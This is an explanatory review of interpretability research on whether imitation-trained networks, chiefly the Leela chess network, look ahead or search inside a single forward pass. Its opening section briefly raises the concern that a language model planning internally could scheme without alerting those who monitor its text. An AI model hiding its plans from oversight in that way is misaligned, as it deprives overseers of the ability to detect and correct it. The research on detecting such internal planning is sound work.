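# Evidence that networks trained only by imitation learn to plan and search internally

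## Imitation, planning and search: what the terms mean and how they are tested

Imitation learning trains a neural network to reproduce existing outputs, such as the moves in an archive of chess games, the words in a body of text, or the solutions to a set of puzzles. Training compares the network's prediction with the recorded output and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that output slightly more probable. The network gets no reward for winning the game or solving the puzzle. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, rewards a network for the results of its own actions. Large language models begin their training by imitation, and several strong chess networks were trained only by imitation.

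Playing chess well seems to require thinking ahead, as does writing a line of verse that has to end on a rhyme. A network that imitates good players may therefore have learned to think ahead, or it may have learned thousands of rules of thumb that yield the same moves without considering the future. Either would lower the training error, and the two can look identical from outside, so researchers have begun to examine what happens inside the networks. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say the answer matters for safety because a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text. Alignment researchers use the term "learned optimisation" when discussing the wider worry that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal.

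### The imitation objective

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action; here the rule is a network. Write s for a situation, a for the action on record and π(a | s) for the probability that the network gives to that action. Over N recorded pairs the loss is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σₖ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

and training looks for the network that makes this number smallest. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the formula in this form for behavioural cloning, the plainest kind of imitation. The same logarithmic loss underlies language models that predict text word by word, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out. They also spell out how little the learner gets. It observes no reward, and the "expert" whose actions fill the record may be any policy at all, good or bad.

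Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and a network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the recorded move is A, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training raises the probability of A, which lowers the loss to 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and would bring it to zero at 1. The loss depends only on the probability given to A, so it is the same whether B loses the queen or wins as quickly as A.

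Now suppose the position occurs ten times in the archive, and six players chose A, three chose B and one chose C. A network that assigns these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90, the lowest possible. Equal probabilities give a loss of 1.10. Assigning 0.98 to A and 0.01 to each of the others gives 1.85, because four of the ten players chose moves to which the network gave a probability of only 0.01. Training therefore moves the network's probabilities towards the frequencies in the record, even if A is a blunder.

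### Whose moves the network copies

The formula doesn't specify where the recorded action came from, and the sources vary widely. Random play is one extreme. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, and another on games from an archive of about 140,000 championship games. Random play contains no strategy, so a network that copies it can benefit from tracking the board but not from working out strong future moves.

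Records of human games contain the players' mistakes as well as their strategy. Maia-2, the chess network that *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines, predicts the move that a player of a given strength would make, including mistakes, across 11 rating bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Text is also a record of human choices. Writers choose some words with later ones in mind, so training a network to predict the next word can reward it for preparing for words further on.

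The chess engine Stockfish searches through many continuations before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in a position, or roughly a second and a half for a typical board. In one version of their training, they kept only the best move.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, provides a more detailed label. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly tries out continuations and returns more often to the promising ones. Leela's move-proposing network learns to match the share of visits that each first move received (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). If moves A, B and C receive 480, 240 and 80 of 800 visits, the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same target that the ten human players produced above.

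Visit counts show how the alternatives ranked, which a single best move does not. But both kinds of label record only the result of the engine's search. They leave out the lines it examined, its evaluations at the end of each and its reasons for dropping one. A network that predicts such labels well need not compute them the way the engine does. The architecture also doesn't determine what a network learns to do. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the same design on human moves to predict how people play, and on move distributions from engine self-play to win games.

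### World model, look-ahead, planning, search

Writers use "planning" to mean several different things, and four claims need to be separated. A chess position from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all four. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only response is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves the rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

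A world model is an internal representation of the current state and of how actions change it. In chess, it would include where each piece stands and the fact that a pawn capturing on g6 empties its old square and opens the lines that ran through it. A world model only keeps track of the game, so a network could have an accurate one and still choose its moves at random.

Look-ahead means that the network represents a future step and uses that representation to choose its current one. For example, before the knight moves to g6, the network's activations would have to represent the later move, rook to h4, and removing that representation would have to lower the probability of knight to g6.

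In planning, the network also chooses a later target, here the mate on h4, and selects the earlier steps because they lead to it. It moves the knight to g6 because Black's capture makes the mate possible.

In search, the network generates at least two continuations, evaluates them and chooses between them. Here it would have to represent a quieter first move as well as the sacrifice, evaluate both, and choose the sacrifice because it rated it higher. A network can look ahead without searching in this sense. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, and state that they did not test whether it compares several. A correct answer does not imply any of the four, since a network that has learned a pattern such as "sacrifice beside a hemmed-in king when a rook can reach the edge" might play knight to g6 without representing the next move.

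In classical AI, whose definition *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) follows, a planning task consists of states, actions, a rule for what each action does, a starting state and a set of goal states. A plan is valid if the agent can carry out each action in turn and the last one reaches a goal state. Validity depends only on the plan itself, so a remembered plan can qualify as well as a newly computed one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) instead defines planning by the process. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching. A plan is merely a sequence of future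 actions, while search requires generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting among them.

Whether a network is said to search can depend on how the term is defined. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same type of network, which learned by reinforcement to solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their work is useful here for its methods, not as evidence about imitation. Both teams found internal plans that drive the network's behaviour. Bush and colleagues liken its procedure to a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search by generating and comparing plans, since they found neither two plans present at once nor any mechanism for weighing one against another.

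### What fits into one forward pass

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. It keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, with weights that depend on what the streams contain, and a small feed-forward network then processes every token separately. Both add their results to the stream. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, 24 heads in each layer and 768 numbers in each token's stream. After the last layer, an output head computes a score, or logit, for every move or word and converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is a forward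 pass, and the numbers computed along the way are the activations.

Each layer processes all tokens at once but depends on the output of the layer below, so a 15-layer network gets 15 rounds of computation, however hard the position is. A conventional engine has no fixed limit because it loops, searching a move deeper or trying another alternative until its time runs out. Any search inside a single forward pass has to fit its longest chain of dependent steps into the available layers. If a line is found to fail only in the last layer, there are no layers left in which to search another.

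This does not rule out search, because the limit applies to sequential steps rather than total computation, and a network might follow several lines in parallel. Some chains of steps can also be shortened. If each layer joins neighbouring stretches of a path in pairs, one-step stretches double in length with each layer, and five layers are enough for 32 steps. But a long, branching calculation in which each step depends on the last will not fit within the limit, so the network has to approximate it.

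The Sokoban network runs its three layers three times before each move, which amounts to nine layers of serial computation, and it carries its internal state over to the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues report that giving it six extra thinking steps at the start, while the puzzle stays unchanged, raises its success rate by 4.7%. Leela's network starts afresh at each position. A language model can partly carry its computation forward, because each word it writes becomes input to the next forward pass.

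### Reading and altering activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations, such as the square where a rook will land two moves later. If the probe succeeds on positions outside its training set, the activations contain that information in some form. But a powerful probe may compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations. To guard against this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and Bush and colleagues trained one on the raw input. The relevant measure is how much better the original probe performs than such a baseline.

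Even a highly accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. One probe used by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted which way the player would step from a given square, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 72 out of 100. Another predicted which way a box would move, and scored 86. The team then edited the activations until the probes gave a different reading, and checked whether the behaviour changed to match. It did in 49% of cases for the boxes and 7% for the player's steps, a much larger gap than the one between the probe scores.

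Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a network's output. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, with a piece added or removed. They then rerun the original with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the altered run. If the correct move becomes much less probable, the replaced activation held information that the output needs and that differs between the two positions. Jenner and colleagues measure this loss in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p); a drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%. A crude alteration changes activations throughout the network, so patching can't single out the important ones. They therefore chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, reasoning that shallow rules of thumb would be mostly unaffected by such a difference. Patching shows where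 the needed information is, but not what it is or what later layers do with it.

Ablation is a blunter test, in which researchers set a component to zero and see how much worse the output gets. The component may be an attention head or a single weight within one. In language models it is often a feature, which is a direction in the activations, found by an auxiliary network, that tends to respond to one concept, such as the word "accountant". A large drop in performance suggests that the output depends on the component. But if the component is rarely zero in normal use, setting it to zero may just disrupt the network in general. Hanna and Ameisen also deleted randomly selected features as a check, and found that this occasionally hurt performance too. A small drop doesn't prove that the component is irrelevant either, because another component may do the same job.

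To steer a network, researchers add a chosen direction to its activations and check whether the output changes as expected. Success shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network ordinarily relies on it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make the Sokoban-playing network act at random and that weak ones could fail to have the intended effect. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, subtract directions to see whether a model no longer produces a word it would otherwise have written later, and they record "can't say" whenever the steered text becomes nonsense.

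The logit lens passes an intermediate layer's activations straight to the network's own output head, so it needs no trained probe. It shows which move the network would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Those layers can still change the move. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles whose solution, sometimes an immediate checkmate, appears in Leela's middle layers but is then replaced by a different move. When the lens yields nothing sensible, the information may still be present in a form the output head cannot use.

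### Four questions for every case

1. Can researchers read a future step out of the network's activations?
2. Does the present output depend on that representation?
3. Does the network compare alternatives?
4. Does the ability carry over to unfamiliar situations?

A successful readout is the easiest of these results to obtain and the weakest evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, even though the task requires no planning.

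To establish dependence, Hanna and Ameisen require two effects. The representation of a later word must cause that word to appear, and it must also shape the words before it so that the later word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have a representation of Austin at "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But "is" would probably have come next whatever the capital, so this example lacks the second effect. Nainani and colleagues apply a similar rule: suppressing the representation must remove the future token and also change the next token and at least one token in between. This rule can miss some real plans, because two different targets can share the same first step, which leaves the next token unchanged.

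Comparison between alternatives is the hardest thing to establish. A network that represents one route and then another may have compared the two, or may simply have corrected the first. Taufeeque and colleagues saw such revisions and regarded them as very limited evidence of search. Convincing evidence would show that the network represents two continuations at the same time, assigns a value to each, and changes its choice when an experimenter swaps the values.

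A test position can be absent from the training data and still closely resemble it. In Ruoss and colleagues' ordinary test set, 14.7% of the boards had also occurred in training, and the rest came from the same sort of game on the same website. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. Li and colleagues withheld every Othello game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 10-by-10 Sokoban levels and got it to solve one of 13 by 17, though only after they had replaced its final output stage with probes. A network that relies on memorised patterns should fail such tests sooner than one that uses a general procedure. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a network that looks ahead competently can still choose a bad move if its world model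 misrepresents the board.

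## Leela Chess Zero: future moves inside a single forward pass

Leela Chess Zero can fairly be described as trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning, depending on how much of its history one includes. Jenner and colleagues studied a version called T82, which never earned rewards for games of its own. An earlier Leela network had played against itself, using tree search to choose each move, and T82 learned from the records of those searches by supervised training. But the records came from a cycle of self-play and retraining, and Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe the whole Leela family as the product of reinforcement learning.

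T82 learned from two main kinds of label. Its policy head, which proposes moves, learned from the shares of search visits described earlier. Its value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, learned from game results. Both heads share a trunk of 15 transformer layers, and training adjusts it to suit both. The trunk therefore also learned from game results, which plain behavioural cloning doesn't use. Jenner and colleagues' findings all concern the trunk, and their experiments don't separate the effects of the move labels from those of the game results.

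The visit counts carry information about the future as well. Sandmann and colleagues give the rule that steers the search. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the probability that the guiding network gave to the move, N is the number of visits so far, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached beyond the move. The number c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose the guiding network gave move A a probability of 0.1 and move B 0.6. After 100 visits, 10 to A and 90 to B, Q is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. If c is 2, A scores 0.78 and B only 0.23, so the next visit goes to A. If this continues, the label will favour A despite the low probability the guiding network gave it, and T82 must predict that label from the starting position alone. Any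 look-ahead in Leela is therefore evidence about imitating a teacher that searches, and doesn't show that a network would learn the same thing from records of human play.

### One token per square

For each of the 64 squares, the input records which piece stands there and whether it belongs to the player to move. It also includes a fixed code that lists every square some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn how chess pieces move. Each square can attend to any other, whereas a word in a typical language model can attend only to earlier words. The feed-forward networks are small for a transformer of this size, so the attention heads do an unusually large share of the computation. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters for this network, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million.

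The policy head computes the score of a move from square s to square t as

logit(s → t) = a(h_s) · b(h_t)

where h_s and h_t are the final activations on the two squares, a and b are small networks, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The score of a move thus depends directly on only two squares, the source square that the piece leaves and the target square where it lands. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network might also store information about *future* moves on the squares of those moves. Had it stored them elsewhere, their methods would probably have missed them.

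The original network takes the last eight positions of the game as input. The team wanted to edit boards without having to make up earlier positions for each one, so they fine-tuned the network to behave the same when given only the current position. It lost no strength. They also left out the external search that the network is normally used with. Even without search, a bot using a slightly smaller Leela policy network, with one forward pass per move, reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

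### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, since rules of thumb are enough for many. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides. They count a move by either side as one move, so the player makes the 1st and 3rd moves and the opponent the 2nd. Every line they used has at least three moves.

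To remove easy puzzles, the team ran a weak network with only 390,000 parameters on all of them and dropped any in which it gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's moves. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave at least 50% to each of the player's moves. The weak network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, which ensured that the line was close to forced. Sandmann and colleagues, who say they applied the same criteria, give the weak network's two thresholds as 5% and 70%. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

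In 83% of the puzzles left after filtering, compared with 47% before, the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Most of the effects described below are much stronger in puzzles with this pattern than in the rest. The team kept only solved puzzles because, when Leela fails, nobody knows which line to look for in its activations. The findings therefore concern hard tactical positions that the network gets right, and they do not measure how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar traces in puzzles whose solution the last layers override.

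### Patching the target square of the third move

The team made the altered boards for activation patching by generating a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each with a pawn added, a pawn removed or some other piece moved to an empty square. They kept a candidate if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They rejected boards that made the position clearly better for the player, since the original winning move might then lose probability because a stronger one had appeared. They chose the remaining board that changed the weak network's probabilities least.

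They then patched one square at one layer at a time. In the knight sacrifice described earlier (knight to g6, pawn takes, rook mates on h4), the two inputs differ only on h6, so patching h6 has the largest effect in early layers. In late layers, the most important square is g6, from which the policy head computes the score of the knight move. In the layers between, the largest effect comes from h4, where the rook lands on the third move.

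The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move by 1.88, which multiplies its odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.153. A move with a probability of 50% would fall to 13%, and one at 90% would fall to 58%.

For comparison, the team found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered one and the two target squares. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. Choosing the strongest square separately for each puzzle favours the other squares, but the gap is still more than threefold.

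The choice of the 1st move therefore depends on information stored at the 3rd move's square. That information need not be the move itself, since a stored attacking pattern might also affect what is represented at h4. The squares of the 2nd move had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where they differ from those of the 1st. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's 1st move look worse.

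### One attention weight out of 1.5 million

If the network computes information about the 3rd move at square h4, that information has to reach g6 before the policy head can use it. To find how it gets there, the team patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

An attention head has one weight for every pair of squares, so L12H12 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight is the one that moves information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st (from h4 to g6 in the example). The authors call this moving information "backward in time", meaning game time, since the network processes all the squares at once.

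They tested the connection by setting that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. It is remarkable that one weight matters this much, since the network has about 1.5 million attention weights (15 layers × 24 heads × 4,096). The patching results are also consistent with this connection, because they show the important information on the 3rd move's square around layers 10 and 11 and on the 1st move's square after layer 12.

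But in most puzzles, removing the single weight had an effect of less than 1.5, so information must often travel by other routes. The result also reverses when the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares, with removal of the other 4,095 weights doing more harm than removal of the single one. L12H12 seems to matter mainly for the common tactic in which the player gives up a piece and then exploits the capture.

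### What the piece would do once it arrived

Looking ahead also requires working out what a future move would achieve. Many of Leela's attention heads follow the movement of one type of piece, so a "knight head" connects each square with those a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues inspected the attention patterns by hand and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread through all the layers. They suspected that the network uses these heads partly to compute what a piece would attack from a square it hasn't yet reached.

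To test this, they took the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move and cut every connection out of the move's target square except the one back to the piece's starting square. If a rook moves from d4 to h4, for example, the rook heads could still represent the move by linking h4 to d4, but could no longer pass on information from h4 about what a rook there would do. They used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the 3rd move, so that there were later moves to work out.

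The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or cutting the connections from a random square, had little effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The cut also affected far more puzzles than the one in L12H12. However, the same heads probably do many simpler jobs, such as tracking which pieces currently attack which squares, and the experiment can't fully separate those jobs from the analysis of future moves.

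### Reading the third move with a probe

To find out whether the activations also identify the 3rd move, the team trained a probe modelled on L12H12. Write h_y for the activations on square y after some layer, t₁ for the target square of the 1st move and t₃ for that of the 3rd. The probe estimates

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

U and V are learned tables of numbers that each compress 768 activations to 32, and c is a learned constant. For each square y, the probe scores how well the compressed activations on y match those on t₁. The softmax function then turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. L12H12 computes part of its attention weights in much the same way. A second probe of the same form starts from the predicted target square and identifies the square the piece comes from.

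The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the third move's target square rises through most of the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on the copy of Leela with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original network, which also receives the earlier positions, and got 90% on solved puzzles.

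The selection of puzzles makes such a high score possible. Each has a nearly forced reply, and Leela finds the 3rd move when it reaches that position. If the opponent had several good replies, the 3rd move would depend on which one they chose, and no probe could predict it reliably. In these forced lines, the probe can decode the 3rd move two moves early, from the squares where patching found the information that the output depends on.

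### The fifth and seventh moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used the same fine-tuned network to study how far ahead these representations extend. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in a sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ. A five-move puzzle such as 11223 contains two sacrifices in a row.

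How much the 5th move matters depends heavily on what happened just before it:

| Last three target squares | What happens on the board | 5-move example | Effect of patching the 5th move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| A, B, C | Three different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Barely any |

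The 3rd move shows the same ranking, with 112 puzzles giving the largest effect and 122 puzzles the smallest. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms for both depths, and that they respond to a pattern of captures wherever it occurs in the line. Head L12H12 supports this reading. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the 1st's. It also connects the 5th to the 3rd. Some cases don't fit the proposed rule. In 12334 puzzles, the rule predicts a connection from the 5th move, but the head mainly links the 3rd to the 1st.

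Other heads also contribute. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. This division suggests that the network uses several specialised mechanisms rather than one general routine for every line. The evidence is less clear outside the sacrificial patterns, because patching any single head has no strong effect in puzzles with the 122 and 123 patterns.

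The 7th move, the player's fourth, seems to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks. Patching its square has a small effect, and a probe predicts the move only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network. The ranking of patterns is also less consistent at this depth. Because long puzzles are scarce, Cruz relaxed the filter for the 2,200 puzzles of this length, allowing the weak network to assign the 1st move a probability of up to 20% and dropping the requirement that the reply be obvious. The network could therefore rely more on rules of thumb in this set than in the original one.

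Probes also recovered the opponent's moves, although patching their squares had no strong effect. In 12345 puzzles, probes could decode both sides' future squares, but the opponent's 4th move was harder to decode than the player's own 5th. The activations therefore contain information about the opponent's replies, and the network may use it in a way that patching one square at a time does not detect.

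Puzzle results alone don't reveal such a limit. Lin and colleagues tested BT4, a larger Leela network that also has 15 layers, on checkmate puzzles without external search. It solved 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. A mate in five takes nine single moves, two beyond the furthest move Cruz found represented in T82. BT4 may represent moves that far ahead in some positions, or it may recognise an attack that usually succeeds and start it without representing the final mate.

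### Two lines at once

All this evidence concerns a single line of moves. To test whether Leela also looks ahead along alternative lines, Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. On each branch, it also had to give at least 70% to the reply and at least 70% to the move after it. The player's four moves, two on each branch, had to land on different squares. Cruz excluded puzzles that end in checkmate, because mates seem to trigger separate mechanisms. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria. The altered boards had to spoil both branches.

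With the branches labeled A and B, patching the target square of B's 1st move raised the log odds of A's 1st move, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, since the two moves share most of the probability and one gains when the other loses. Patching the target square of B's 3rd move also often raised the log odds of A's 1st move, which is more telling. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several sequences rather than only one.

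This result is good evidence that the activations hold parts of two continuations in the same forward pass, but weaker evidence that the network compares them. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching damages the network's analysis of B enough to halve B's weight, A rises to 45/77.5, or 58%, simply because the probabilities must add up to 1. Two calculations that never interact before the final layer would produce the same result. In these puzzles, L12H12 does keep the two branches mostly separate, carrying information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each. It also linked squares across branches only in a few hand-made positions, each with two different mates.

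The patching results also come from a small sample, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles for the four patterns. In at least half of the selected positions, the network already noticeably favoured one branch.

Lin and colleagues trained auxiliary networks to reproduce BT4's attention and feed-forward layers using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable chess meaning. One, for example, marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. In a position where the queen could give mate on h7, copying this feature onto h7 cut the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 9.32%, as one would expect if the network now treated the square as defended. This shows that a feature inside the network can act as a reason for or against a particular move, which any evaluation of alternatives would need.

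For each of BT4's two preferred moves in a position, the team then listed the 100 features whose removal most affected that move's probability. They measured overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. It averaged 7.05%, or about 13 of the 100 features in each list. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%.

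Lin and colleagues also removed earlier features and measured how much later ones changed. In those confident positions, removing a feature from one move's list changed later features on the same list by 67.1% on average, and features on the rival move's list by 1.8%. They call this parallel reasoning. The separation is partly due to the policy head, which scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on, and it could also arise if the network applied a separate rule of thumb to each move. If BT4 does compare its candidate moves, these figures suggest that little of the comparison happens before the final scores.

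These results do not establish search as defined earlier. Leela's activations contain parts of more than one continuation, and the final scores determine the move. But no experiment has isolated a value that the network assigns to the end of each continuation, or swapped two such values to see whether the chosen move changes accordingly.

No one has recovered the full procedure Leela uses to look ahead, and Jenner and colleagues say they cannot describe the algorithm. Lin and colleagues report a more complete chain of computation, but only for one position in which BT4 looks ahead. Their auxiliary networks also reproduce the original layers only approximately, with errors of up to 30% of the size of a layer's output. No one knows how Leela picks out a promising third move in the first place.

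## Leela Chess Zero: calculation or stored patterns

A player who sacrifices a knight because the rook will then mate on h4 may have calculated the line or remembered the same attack from earlier games. A critic of Jenner and colleagues' paper argues that their findings would also fit a network that relies on memory. On this view, Leela has learned multi-move patterns, which describe where pieces must be able to go later as well as where they stand now. One such pattern might be a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that has to capture it and a rook with a clear path to h4. A network that matches this pattern has to store information about h4 and move it to g6, so patching either square would make the sacrifice less probable.

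The critic distinguishes the two methods by how well they generalise. A procedure for calculating accepts any position as input, so it should cope with unusual ones and need relatively little training data. A network that stores patterns needs many examples of each pattern to learn all the details that matter, such as whether a distant bishop guards h4.

Part of this dispute is over what counts as look-ahead, since a stored multi-move pattern could meet the definition given earlier. The critic disputes a stronger claim, that Leela runs a general procedure for working out the consequences of moves. Patching and probing can't settle whether it does, because they would give the same results if Leela relied on stored patterns instead.

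### Win estimates on composed problems

The critic therefore turned to Leela's value head, which estimates the chance of winning. That estimate should be high if the network picks the first move of a combination because it has found the mate, but it might be only moderate if the network picks the move because such sacrifices often work.

The test positions came from a collection of 193,704 problems kept by the German association of chess composers. Composers try to make the solution hard to guess, and their positions seldom resemble real games, so patterns learned from games should help less. After problems with invented rules were removed and the solutions were checked with Stockfish, 54,424 remained. In many of these, White is so far ahead that the only difficulty is finding the fastest win, which Leela never learned to do. The critic kept the 1,895 problems with a single winning move,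 of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela found the first move in a little over half of them. That is far above chance, since a typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. But it solved deep mates more often than shallow ones, whereas people who calculate find deep mates harder. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved and 30% on those it missed, whatever their depth. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to zero even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation accounts for no substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but conceded that the results would also fit a mixture of mostly stored patterns and occasional look-ahead.

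The result on depth is weak evidence because, as the critic points out, the composer of a short mate has few moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move is probably less obvious than in a long mate. On mates from ordinary Lichess games, BT4, the larger network that Lin and colleagues studied, does worse as the mates get longer. That doesn't show that the network calculates either, because long mates are rarer and a network would have fewer chances to learn patterns for them.

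The win estimates are more informative, but the value head doesn't report whether a winning move exists. It learned from the results of games, and a player may miss a win. Sandmann and colleagues make this precise with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position s to the values of the positions that follow it:

V(s) = Σₘ π(m | s) · V(s → m)

Here π(m | s) is the probability of playing move m, and V(s → m) is the value for the same player after that move. Suppose Leela gives the winning move a probability of 45%, with a 90% chance of winning after it and a 5% chance after any other move. The estimate for the original position is then 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 43%. A figure near 40% could therefore come from a network that rates the winning line highly but would often play another move.

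The equation holds approximately for Leela. On 23,601 Lichess puzzles that the network solves, the value head's win estimate averages 63.0%, and the right-hand side of the equation gives 70.4%. On 8,648 puzzles that it gets wrong, the two figures are 21.6% and 23.0%. The value head's estimate is thus about 41 percentage points higher on solved puzzles than on unsolved ones, compared with ten points on the composed problems. Choosing the right move is much more closely linked to a high win estimate in the Lichess puzzles, although the unsolved ones may also be harder in other ways.

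### Luck, and a filter against it

Jenner replied that the composed problems are probably too hard for Leela. It may get many first moves right partly by luck, because the winning move looks natural, and a low win estimate would then be unsurprising. His team had used a weaker network to filter out such cases. The critic had also considered such a filter, but worried that people would object to selecting puzzles that transformers are bad at and then showing that a bigger transformer is bad at them too.

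Jenner and the critic agree on a good deal. Jenner finds it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He objects mainly to the claim that the test rules out a larger role for look-ahead. The critic believes that a network moving from pattern recognition towards search should reach a turning point, after which a general method replaces much of its stored knowledge. In the critic's view, Leela has not reached it. Jenner doubts that there is such a point on the scale between a look-up table and brute-force search, but if there is one, he would probably also put Leela below it.

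The critic also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly to the new task, while stored attacking patterns would help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition. He knew of no experiment for which he and the critic would clearly predict different results.

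### A set of move probabilities for every layer

Sandmann and colleagues examined whether Leela plays the right move after computing it. They adapted the logit lens to read a policy off each layer. Leela rescales its activations after every attention and feed-forward step, so a middle layer's activations are not in the form the policy head normally receives. For each layer, they set the output of all later attention and feed-forward steps to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the unchanged policy head. This gives a probability for every legal move at the input and after each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

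These policies then played each other. The policy read from the input had an Elo rating of 351, and those read from layers 5 to 10 had ratings between 993 and 1,082. The rating then rose to 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The steepest gains begin around layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12.

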